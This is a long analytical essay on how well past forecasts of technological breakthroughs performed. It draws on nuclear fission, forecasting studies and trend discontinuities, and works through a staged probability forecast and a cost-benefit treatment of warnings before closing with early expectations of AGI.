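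Aird has doubts about the other cases too. Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard into thinking about chain reactions, so it was no coincidence that the idea came soon afterwards, and Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion. Fermi's "remote possibility" meant 10%, which may have been a reasonable estimate. Ord mentions a "staggering list" of scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight impossible or decades away, but names none of them. Yudkowsky refers to a list of quotations that gives no sources. Aird looked up the first and last and could substantiate only the first.

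Aird mainly objected to how Ord and Yudkowsky chose their examples. They wanted to show that experts can be badly wrong, so they presumably looked for or remembered cases where experts had been. Anyone searching the whole history of technology could probably find four such cases even if experts were right 99% of the time, and could certainly find four if they were right 1% of the time, so the examples hardly help us choose between those possibilities. Aird agreed with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded, but thought their examples supported it less clearly than they implied.

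Several readers thought Aird was too lenient. One said that if a dismissal can provoke someone to refute it, technology is even harder to predict than Ord claimed, because Rutherford could not have known that his speech would have this effect. Aird partly accepted this but doubted that it happens often enough to make experts' forecasts worse than useless. Another reader argued that it makes little difference whether an expert's estimate is wrong or is good but stated so badly that everybody misunderstands it. Aird replied that bad communication is easy to fix by asking for a number, as Rabi did.

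A third reader complained that people can always find a reason why an embarrassing prediction wasn't a serious one. This seems the strongest reply, because most predictions people now rely on have the same defects. If Wright's remark was too casual to count, so are many remarks that experts today make to journalists.

Yudkowsky claimed that experts who can't see how to do something will call it decades away whether it is two years off or fifty, so their estimates carry almost no information. He did not claim, as the examples suggest, that "fifty years" usually turns out to mean two. Four stories can't test his claim. A test would require collecting what experts said at many different times, without regard to what happened next, and checking whether they predicted shorter waits as the event approached.

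### At least two in a hundred

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts progress in AI, replied to Aird that even hand-picked examples are useful if they come from a small enough set. If there have been 100 important technological advances, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, and those two took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances did so. He concluded that, in that case, another important advance has at least a 2% chance of doing the same.

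The 2% lower bound holds even though the two examples were hand-picked, because the other 98 advances can only add surprises. They could add anywhere from none to 98, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Even a 2% rate is worth worrying about. If each of the next ten important advances has an independent 2% chance of surprising nearly everyone, the chance of at least one such surprise is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

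The figure depends heavily on the length of the list. Kokotajlo said he had no principled way of judging importance, and thought nuclear weapons and flight might make the top twenty, in which case the bound would be 10%. On a list of a thousand, it would be 0.2%. The bound also fails if people put nuclear weapons on the list partly because they were so surprising, since the list would then favor surprising advances.

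Many readers of the news from Hiroshima already knew of the idea of an atomic bomb and were surprised by its timing. The example supports a bound on how often the world fails to foresee when an important advance will come, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the world fails to foresee that such an advance is possible.

Kokotajlo's bound doesn't settle Ord's question either. Ord wanted to know how far to trust experts who confidently dismiss a technology, which requires counting dismissals instead of important advances. Suppose experts had dismissed 500 proposed inventions and two of them had arrived soon afterwards. The experts would have been right 99.6% of the time, even if those two made up 2% of the hundred most important advances. Ord could reasonably answer that a 0.4% chance of error is still too high when the mistake might be fatal, but that argument is about the stakes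 and would hold even if the experts had a good record.

### How many forecasts come true?

Researchers can avoid hand-picking predictions by scoring every one in a collection. They most often discuss a list from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND. The list contains a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

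Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds in science rate each of the hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the method, which used a scale from 1 (a truly remarkable prediction that had come true) through 3 (something that might still happen) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

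About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in any other field. Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers, satellite broadcasts to people's homes and cheap worldwide communication. They were wrong about human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defences against ballistic missiles. The missile defences would have mattered most to the balance of power.

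Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book is evidence that they didn't. They described its 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put each of the first hundred above 83%. If they gave all of them 90%, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

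An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), covers many more forecasters. It compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. People with technical expertise did at most slightly better than people without it, and even in their own subjects, specialists did no better than others. Predictions that things would stay as they were came true about as often as predictions of change.

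That last finding bears on Ord's argument because Wise counted the sceptics along with the enthusiasts. It suggests that experts' doubts deserve about as little trust as their promises. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of new technologies significantly less well than the technologies themselves. Nuclear weapons may have been an exception, because their destructive effect was easier to foresee than the way to release the energy.

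Fye and colleagues (2013) tried to find out what makes a forecast accurate. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes their study design. The researchers used only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame, which ruled out statements such as "robotics will become more important". They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, time horizon, field and country of origin, and the maturity and complexity of the technology.

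Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. However, expert-based methods produced the most forecasts whose events happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasters were no more likely to expect events too early than too late.

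This fits the difference between forecasting that an advance is possible and forecasting when it will happen, but the comparison may make quantitative methods look better than they are. Forecasters can extrapolate only quantities that people have measured for some time, and those quantities are probably easier to predict. In 1935, for example, nobody could have plotted the energy released by fission, though someone could at least have asked an expert about it.

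Forecasts of military technology have the best accuracy scores. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed 1990s predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems, and found them quite accurate. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

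This should only partly reassure a government that fears a strategic surprise. In War on the Rocks, Kott explains that he studied such long horizons because a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the science behind it takes another ten years or more. Much of the science behind the weapons of 2020 therefore already existed when people made the forecasts, which put the forecasters in a position like that of RAND's engineers in 1946 rather than that of somebody trying to predict fission in 1933.

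### Three science-fiction writers

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how well past thinkers predicted the future if we don't select those famous for being right. To find out, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had a small firm, Arb Research, score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he chose them simply because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

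Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and ignored their fiction. It extracted every prediction about technology it could find and judged whether each had come true. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. The table shows how many of the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead came true, excluding ambiguous ones.

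| Writer | All predictions | About technical capability only | Difficult (rated 4 or 5) | Difficult, technical and clearly dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robots would be exploring all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about the common cold, saying both that people would still be looking for a cure and that they would have found one.

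Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Heinlein's is bad and Clarke's is somewhere in between, which he considers fine for people who were mostly guessing. But the figures are less reliable than they look. If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The scorers also rated difficulty decades later, when they could know how things had turned out. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than overall, which would be odd if the ratings measured difficulty well.

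Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about forecasting, judged a different group much more harshly. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 86% on the same list of predictions. Karnofsky cites two other projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of those for 2009 were at least weakly true, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

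The gap between 7% and 86% must come mainly from the scorers, because they were judging the same list, though Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 may also have differed in quality. A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the judge was. Albright's panel of eight rated the forecasts independently, which was a better safeguard than a single critic, though the panelists disagreed a good deal about the vaguer forecasts.

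### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser (2019) collected studies like these for a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. He also paid the team behind one of the studies to do another, but it had many of the same problems.

Some old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964 somebody predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is much easier to check (the actual figure was about 370). Other forecasts are precise but still hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the two sources the team found had no figures for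 exactly that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Often nobody planned to check their forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Since the studies weren't experiments, they can't show that a forecasting method caused the accuracy associated with it.

But the most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Kahn and Wiener's 45% would be impressive if well-informed people in 1967 had expected only 10% of the list to come true, and poor if they had expected 80%, but nobody asked them. Without such a comparison, a forecaster can get an excellent score by predicting near-certainties, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years.

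The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by giving his forecasters a fixed set of answers, so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. In his earlier project, forecasts that looked mostly three to five years ahead were closer to chance than those that looked one or two years ahead, although the difference was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed. But Tetlock's forecasters were asked questions such as whether a party would keep its majority or whether a country's defence spending would rise, so we can't assume that the same rates apply to discoveries.

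All these studies also start with forecasts and count how many came true. To learn how often major advances are foreseen, we would have to start with the advances and count how many somebody had predicted. Kahn and Wiener's 45 successes would cover three quarters of the comparable innovations that appeared between 1967 and 2000 if there were 60 of them, but only a tenth if there were 450. The economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record in Luu's survey, mostly because he makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. Somebody could keep a perfect record this way without ever foreseeing a discovery.

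### Jumps in a trend

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, began with the advances and looked for discontinuities, which are jumps in a measured capability equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015) started with a list of suspected cases and asked readers to suggest others. Because the group chose technologies that seemed to have advanced abruptly, its results can't show how common abrupt progress is in general.

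By 2020 AI Impacts had found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the previous rate, on at least one measure. They included the 1858 launch of the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, and the yttrium superconductor of 1987.

The arrival of nuclear weapons was one of the largest jumps. Grace calculated that, weight for weight, the power of the best explosives had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times when the first nuclear weapons appeared. At the earlier rate of about 550 years per doubling, that increase would have taken about 6,000 years, an estimate AI Impacts later raised to about 7,000. According to Grace, the best explosive then went from 4,500 times the potency of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times in 1960, another ten doublings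 in fifteen years.

She attributes the jump to physics. Chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, and there was no source in between that engineers could have used first. The need for a critical mass, which rules out weak bombs, explains very little of the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission. Even if explosives had improved steadily over the seven years from then to Hiroshima, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

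However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though it considered the evidence weak. A rough calculation shows why. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the three bombs exploded in 1945 released as much energy as roughly 57,000 tons of TNT. That comes to about $35,000 a ton, when TNT itself cost a few hundred dollars a ton at most. This overstates the cost of the three bombs, because the $2 billion also paid for factories that went on producing material for cheaper bombs. Even so, it took some time for nuclear explosives to become cheaper than TNT for the same explosive power.

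Some critics who think this exercise proves nothing are right that anyone who tries enough measures will find one that shows a smooth trend, but the two measures here matter for different practical reasons. Cost per ton determines how much destruction a country can afford. Power per kilogram determines how much one aircraft can deliver, and it was the increase in this measure that changed the strategic position. Conventional bombing could already destroy a city, as almost 300 American bombers showed when they burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945. But a defender who shot down 95% of such a force would have saved most of the city, whereas even a few surviving bombers with nuclear weapons could destroy it.

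Whether an event counts as a jump in a trend depends on earlier measurements, not on whether it surprised experts. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in the size of ships, but Londoners had watched it being built beside the Thames for years. Alexander Fleming found penicillin by accident, yet it didn't qualify as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition. The discovery of fission astonished physicists in January 1939, but explosives became no more powerful that year.

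An advance can be a huge jump without surprising the people who made it. By July 1945, the physicists at Los Alamos had spent months preparing to test a nuclear bomb. They disagreed about how large the explosion would be, but someone who knew only the history of explosives would have thought any nuclear explosion absurd.

Kokotajlo suggested to Aird that the discontinuities might be a fairer sample than the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and Wright. This is a good idea, because AI Impacts chose them for their place in a trend, not for what experts had said about them. Someone would still have to find out what specialists had expected a few years before each one. The sample would also leave out important advances that came gradually, which people may have foreseen more often.

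### Can data or machines predict a discovery?

Statisticians can estimate how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of work at Oxford on time-series models of performance curves, which show how a measure such as a product's cost changes over time.

In the simplest model of this kind, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. Suppose the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, and a forecaster with m years of data wants to look τ years ahead. The future shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of her error. She also has to estimate the average yearly change from her data. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and because the mistake repeats every year, it contributes K²τ²/m. The total variance is therefore

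K²(τ + τ²/m)

With twenty years of data, the standard deviation of a forecaster's error is 2.5K for a forecast five years ahead and about 6.3K for one twenty years ahead. She can test the model by hiding the later years of an old series, forecasting them, and comparing her errors with those of a forecast that assumes no change. Few of the forecasters in *The Year 2000* or the 1990s military literature could have run such a test beforehand.

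But the model assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones. In 1940, it would have given almost no chance that the power of explosives would double eleven times in five years. The model is useful for forecasting when a known technology will reach some level, but it fails when a new discovery changes the physics that the technology relies on.

Publication data might give earlier warning, since scientists usually publish a discovery before anyone builds something with it. The disruption measures that Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues examined in 2025 can't give that warning on their own, because they identify a discovery only after other scientists have started citing it. A count of papers has the same limit. It would have shown the burst of work on fission in 1939, which might have been very useful to a government, but it couldn't have shown in 1938 that fission was coming.

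Other researchers are testing whether language models can predict experimental results directly. Scale Labs has built a test called SciPredict from recent papers in physics, biology and chemistry. For each experiment, experts record the set-up and any relevant background separately from the result. The model then has to predict the result, with or without the background. It also has to estimate its confidence, how hard the question is, and whether anyone could predict the result without doing the experiment. Scale Labs says that language models often struggle with this kind of task.

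These are forecasts only in a limited sense, because the experiments have already taken place. The model is predicting results it isn't supposed to have seen, rather than results that are years away. Comparing its answers with and without the background shows how much the background helps. For strategic forecasting, a more useful baseline would be the probabilities specialists gave after seeing the same set-up, especially for experiments whose results surprised the field.

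A good score would not mean that the model can choose experiments, because somebody has already decided that the experiment is worth doing and described it to the model. Bednorz and Müller's main achievement was to try a copper oxide at all. However, a model that predicted barium would have been valuable in 1934, when Fermi's group had the right experiment but misread the result.

A test drawn from published papers also takes its answer key from them, so it repeats any errors they contain. If examiners had written such a test in the summer of 1934, they would probably have accepted element 93 as the product of Fermi's experiment and marked a prediction of barium wrong.

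## How can the impact of a possible breakthrough be forecast?

Physicists could have calculated the energy of fission years before anyone discovered it. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, that any reaction that leaves nuclei more tightly bound releases energy. A forecaster who knows the atomic masses can therefore calculate that energy before anyone knows how to cause the reaction.

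### Five steps

The historical record suggests a procedure of five steps, each of which guards against a mistake that somebody made.

1. Bound the impact by physical limits, even if nobody knows a route. A forecaster in 1939 could have compared a kilogram of uranium-235, worth about 20,000 tons of TNT, with the munitions ship that blew up at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917, with a force of about 2,900 tons, and flattened nearly everything within half a mile. The radius of destruction grows roughly as the cube root of the energy, so the kilogram would do the same out to 0.5 × (20,000/2,900)^(1/3), or nearly a mile. This rules out Churchill's guess that uranium might be no more dangerous than existing explosives. It also rules out a claim by William Laurence of the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear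 Fission*, quote it from May 1939.

2. Define the milestone exactly, so that anyone can settle the forecast later without asking what the forecaster meant. Gordin showed how "five years" to a Soviet bomb survived for years because nobody did this.

3. Forecast possibility, route, date and rival separately. When Bohr dismissed a bomb because it would take the effort of a whole country, he was nearly right about the effort, but he had also assumed, without arguing for it, that no country would make one. The analysts who predicted a missile gap made the opposite mistake when they took the Soviet ability to build missiles for a decision to build them.

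4. List in advance the observations that would change the estimate. If the CIA's analysts had written down how much calcium would make them doubt their ore figures, they would have found it harder to keep the figures when the calcium reports came in. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, did better. To find out whether Germany was working on a bomb, they suggested watching the Czech uranium mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They also said which experiment would settle their main uncertainty, the critical size. Their list had a gap, because they thought a separation plant could be too small to attract attention. The American ones were enormous.

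5. State probabilities in numbers. Rabi learned what Fermi meant by a "remote possibility" only because he asked. In March 1939 George Pegram wrote to the US Navy that he thought a uranium explosive unlikely but worth exploring, and Fermi then briefed its officers. Neither seems to have given them a figure. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi spoke "in his cautious way" and that nothing came of the meeting. He was a little unfair to the Navy, since Badash and colleagues found that it offered $1,500 for research.

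### A fission bomb by 1945

Suppose a forecaster tries to follow these steps in early February 1939, a few days after American physicists heard about fission. She wants the probability that somebody will set off a fission bomb by the end of 1945. She counts any explosion, in a test or in war, that gets most of its energy from fission and is at least as powerful as 1,000 tons of TNT.

She doesn't yet know whether a splitting nucleus releases spare neutrons. Edward Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that nobody knew at the end of January. Even if the nucleus does release them, too many may escape, or uranium or impurities may absorb them without further fission, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of Smyth's history.

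The forecaster breaks her question into four conditions and gives each a probability, assuming the ones above it hold. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, not records from the time.

| Condition | February 1939 | April 1939 | March 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some form of uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction | 30% | 63% | 85% |
| Somebody finds a practical way to make enough of it for a bomb | 40% | 40% | 80% |
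| A government starts an all-out effort by the end of 1942 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| That effort succeeds by the end of 1945 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| All four | 1.3% | 2.7% | 14% |

The bottom row is the product of the four above it. For February 1939 this is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.0126, or about 1.3%.

In March and April, experiments in New York and Paris gave averages of about 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. Suppose she takes them together to show that the number is more than two. She thinks she would have had an 80% chance of seeing such a result if an explosive chain reaction is possible, and a 20% chance if it isn't, since the measurements could be wrong or the uranium might absorb too many neutrons anyway. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives

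(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

The first condition is now about twice as likely as before, and so is the bomb. She has not changed the other three, though she could reasonably have raised the second, because more neutrons also mean a smaller critical mass. The last column shows what she might have thought a year later, with Europe at war, if she had read the Frisch-Peierls memorandum.

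Hindsight can easily bias an exercise like this, because anyone doing it now knows that a bomb exploded in July 1945. One check is to compare the result with what people thought at the time. According to Badash and colleagues, British physicists who read the French results in April 1939 gave a power source even odds and thought an explosive far less likely. A forecast of 2.7% fits that view reasonably well.

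The list of conditions also depends partly on hindsight. Bohr didn't suggest until that February that the rare isotope was responsible for most of the fissions, so a forecaster at the start of the month could hardly have listed the difficulty of separating it. She would also have missed plutonium. If she had known of two independent ways to make the material, each with a 40% chance of working, the second condition would have risen to 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A forecaster who multiplies conditions can easily get too low an answer because she leaves out routes that nobody has thought of. She can also get a low answer by splitting the question into many conditions, since ten conditions at 80% each come to only 11%. That answer is too low if the conditions tend to succeed together and she hasn't allowed for it.

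### Trends against physical limits

Some forecasters prefer extrapolating from a technology's history to reasoning from physics. For explosives, this method fails whichever curve one fits. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump made by nuclear weapons at 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming exponential progress. A straight line, or an exponential that ignores early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

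People who prefer to reason from physical limits think this discredits the method. In the online discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one critic argued that a forecaster early in the twentieth century would have learned far more about nuclear weapons from the masses of atoms than from the improvement of conventional explosives. The critic added that the starting point of a trend can be arbitrary. The first steam engine, for example, dates from many centuries earlier if one counts the steam-powered devices of antiquity.

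Those who forecast from trends have a good reply in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), which reports that the first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use, and that improvement is then very quick. Korzekwa admits he hasn't checked this rigorously and that the atomic bomb is a clear exception. He thinks the bomb was an exception because fissile material was so scarce and expensive, and the war so urgent, that nobody wanted to use it on a crude device just to show that the principle worked. The laser's physical advantage over earlier light sources was at least as large as the bomb's over TNT, yet the first laser wasn't very useful, because its builders were free to start with something simple.

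The critic answered that the Hiroshima bomb was also crude and inefficient, yet far more powerful than any conventional bomb. That is true, but it doesn't answer the example of the laser. A forecaster can learn from a physical limit how good a technology could become, but little about how close the first working example will come to that limit or when anyone will build it. In 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He was right about the energy, but a century later nobody had built a commercial fusion power station.

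Physicists can also misjudge the limit. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to Otto Frisch in 1939, Frisch concluded that fission couldn't release enough neutrons, because otherwise uranium deposits would already have exploded. His reasoning held for ordinary ore, but he applied it to uranium in every form. A year later he and Peierls calculated that pure uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction.

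A forecaster can use both methods if she treats the trend as holding only while the same physics applies. Suppose that in the spring of 1939 she gave a 97% chance that the best explosive of 1945 would be about twice as potent as TNT, and a 3% chance that it would be 4,500 times as potent, which is Grace's figure for the actual bomb. The trend still gives her most likely outcome, but her average forecast is 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 4,500, or about 137 times the potency of TNT, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. A government concerned with the survival of its cities would have needed to consider that case, even though an army ordering shells for 1940 could ignore it.

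### Why impact is harder to forecast than occurrence

Someone who knew in 1939 that the bomb would work would still have had to guess how it would affect the balance of power. That effect depended partly on the bomb's cost. An early official estimate in the National Security Archive put the cost of a separation plant at up to $100 million and other costs at about $30 million. The project eventually cost about fifteen times that total. Several countries might have been able to build bombs during the war at the estimated cost, but perhaps only the United States could at the actual cost.

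Prices also change after the first success. AI Impacts estimates that a 1946 nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, excluding development costs. By the same rough method, weapons that the United States was planning in 2013 would cost about $400 per ton.

Other inventions can reverse a breakthrough's effect. The IMF (2025) recalls that the spinning jenny made yarn cheaper after it appeared in the 1760s. People bought more cloth, so employers needed more weavers and paid them better. Then machines took over weaving too, and the hand-loom weavers were ruined. A forecast based on the jenny alone, even with a perfect understanding of it, would have been right about the weavers for some decades and then badly wrong. The atomic bomb's impact also depended on other inventions. If it had needed a boat, as Einstein's letter suggested, it would mainly have threatened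 ports. Long-range bombers, and later missiles, made it a threat to nearly every city.

A technology's effects can also spread slowly. Timmerman Report's *Learning From History How to Think About the Technology of the Moment* (2023) quotes the economist Carlota Perez, who says that a single technology, "however powerful and versatile", is not a technological revolution. In her account, a revolution needs a system of related uses and innovations, which takes time to grow. When Fermi briefed the Navy in 1939, its officers were more interested in submarines that could stay underwater indefinitely than in explosives. They had identified a real military use, but the first nuclear submarine did not go to sea until 1955.

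Politics is probably the hardest part to foresee. Frisch and Peierls wrote that they didn't feel competent to judge the bomb's strategic value, but suggested it might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. Five years later, with British consent, the United States dropped two on cities. Frisch and Peierls could predict the civilian deaths from the physics, but they couldn't have known how much the war would change what their own side was willing to do. Eisenhower similarly underestimated the alarm over Sputnik. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that the effects of cars and social media on society came from complicated interactions between people and machines, and couldn't have been worked out from the machines alone.

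### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasting a weapon can help bring it about. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), the memorandum triggered the British wartime programme. The British report that followed in 1941 spurred Roosevelt's science advisers into action (International Churchill Society, 2013). Frisch and Peierls had asked the government to keep their paper secret because even a rumour linking uranium separation with a bomb "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines".

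In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a review in which he calculated that all the uranium in a large enough mass would react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Badash and colleagues say that scientists in Britain, France and the United States saw their fears realised in it. Shortly before the war C. P. Snow, who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, argued that every large laboratory would get the same results, so America had to make the bomb before Germany did. If enough people accept such an argument, somebody will build the bomb, even if nobody would have otherwise.

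A forecast can change the outcome it predicts when funding depends on it. Suppose officials will pay for a project only if a forecaster gives it at least a 10% chance of success by some date. The chance is 30% with their money and 3% without it. They will pay if she says 30% but not if she says 3%, so either forecast would be accurate, and she can't use accuracy to choose between them.

Forecasting is harder when officials act on the forecast to prevent the event. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if officials ignore it and a 3% chance if they take precautions, which they will do if the forecast is 10% or more. A forecast of 30% would lower the chance to 3%, while a forecast of 3% would leave it at 30%, so the forecaster can't announce any single probability that will turn out to be correct. A warning that succeeds in preventing the disaster will also look like a false alarm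 afterwards.

She can avoid both problems by giving officials two forecasts, one for each decision they might make. RAND's engineers did something like this in 1946 when they gave their satellite's date relative to a decision to build it. Similarly, according to the official history of the bomb, the time and money required in 1940 depended on policy as well as on science. Only one of the forecasts can later be scored, but officials need both to see what difference their decision would make.

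### Missed warnings and false alarms

Officials who hear a warning have to decide how likely the danger must be before they act. Let p be the probability of the danger, L the loss if it catches them unprepared, C the cost of preparing, and r the share of the loss that preparation would prevent. If they do nothing, their expected loss is pL. If they prepare, it is C + p(1 − r)L. Preparing is better when prL is greater than C.

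Suppose an American official in 1939 thought there was a 1% chance that an enemy would get the atomic bomb first, and that an American project would prevent half the resulting damage. The project eventually cost $2 billion, so starting it at once would have been worthwhile only if the damage would otherwise have exceeded $2 billion / (0.01 × 0.5) = $400 billion, over four years of American national output at the time. Someone might put the cost of losing a world war that high, but the case would have been hard to make when nobody had yet achieved a nuclear chain reaction.

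The official could fund small experiments before deciding whether to spend $2 billion. A government committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November 1939 that a bomb was a possibility and recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for measurements. Smyth records that the first payment was $6,000. Estimates made in 1940 put the time and cost of finding out whether a chain reaction in uranium and graphite would work at about a year and $100,000. If such experiments raised the official's estimate from 1% to 10%, the loss needed to justify the whole project would fall from $400 billion to $40 billion.

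False alarms are also cheap at this stage. A government that spent $6,000 investigating each of 300 surprising results in physics, and found nothing of military use in 299 of them, would have spent $1.8 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Missing the one that mattered could have been far worse than wasting that money. This is a good reason to investigate many unlikely dangers a little, but a much weaker reason to mount an all-out response to any of them.

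The calculation changes if preparing might cause harm. Suppose a crash programme has a 5% chance of starting an arms race that would cost $40 billion. That adds $2 billion to its expected cost, so at a 10% probability of danger, the threatened loss must exceed $80 billion instead of $40 billion to justify the programme. Measurements on graphite were unlikely to provoke anyone as long as the physicists kept them secret. Building hundreds of missiles was more likely to provoke a response, and the officials who believed in the missile gap should have included the Soviet reaction in the expected cost.

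An alarm also needs a condition for ending it. Early in 1944 British intelligence thought a German atomic weapon unlikely. In a memo quoted in Restricted Data, Groves replied to Field Marshal John Dill that he agreed, but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". With so much at stake, he was right not to relax just because a German weapon seemed unlikely. But he also wanted the reports of German raw materials and the early interest of German scientists to be "explained away" first. Hardly any alarm would meet that standard for ending, because there is nearly always some report left to explain.

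With a numerical estimate, he could have set a point at which to stop. If the threatened loss was $400 billion, the project would prevent half of it, and finishing the work would cost another $1 billion, then the German threat justified continuing only while its probability was above 0.5%. The papers that Allied investigators captured in Strasbourg late that year might well have lowered the probability below 0.5%, although by then the American government also wanted the bomb for the war against Japan.

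## Is advanced AI a discovery that has been foreseen?

Groves at least knew what event he was worried about, whereas people who forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about what they are forecasting. Most call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and roughly mean AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People have expected something like it for decades and have usually thought its impact would be enormous, but they still disagree about how it will be achieved, when, and by whom first.

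### An old expectation

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that machines might one day think. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would be able to fool an average questioner 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought somebody would probably build such a machine before 2000, but his date and Turing's both proved too early.

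Other people predicted the impact with even less idea of how it would come about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production to a general law of accelerating progress in 1904, and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a similar runaway inevitable, and wrote that it was "not important" that nobody could yet predict the process that would cause it.

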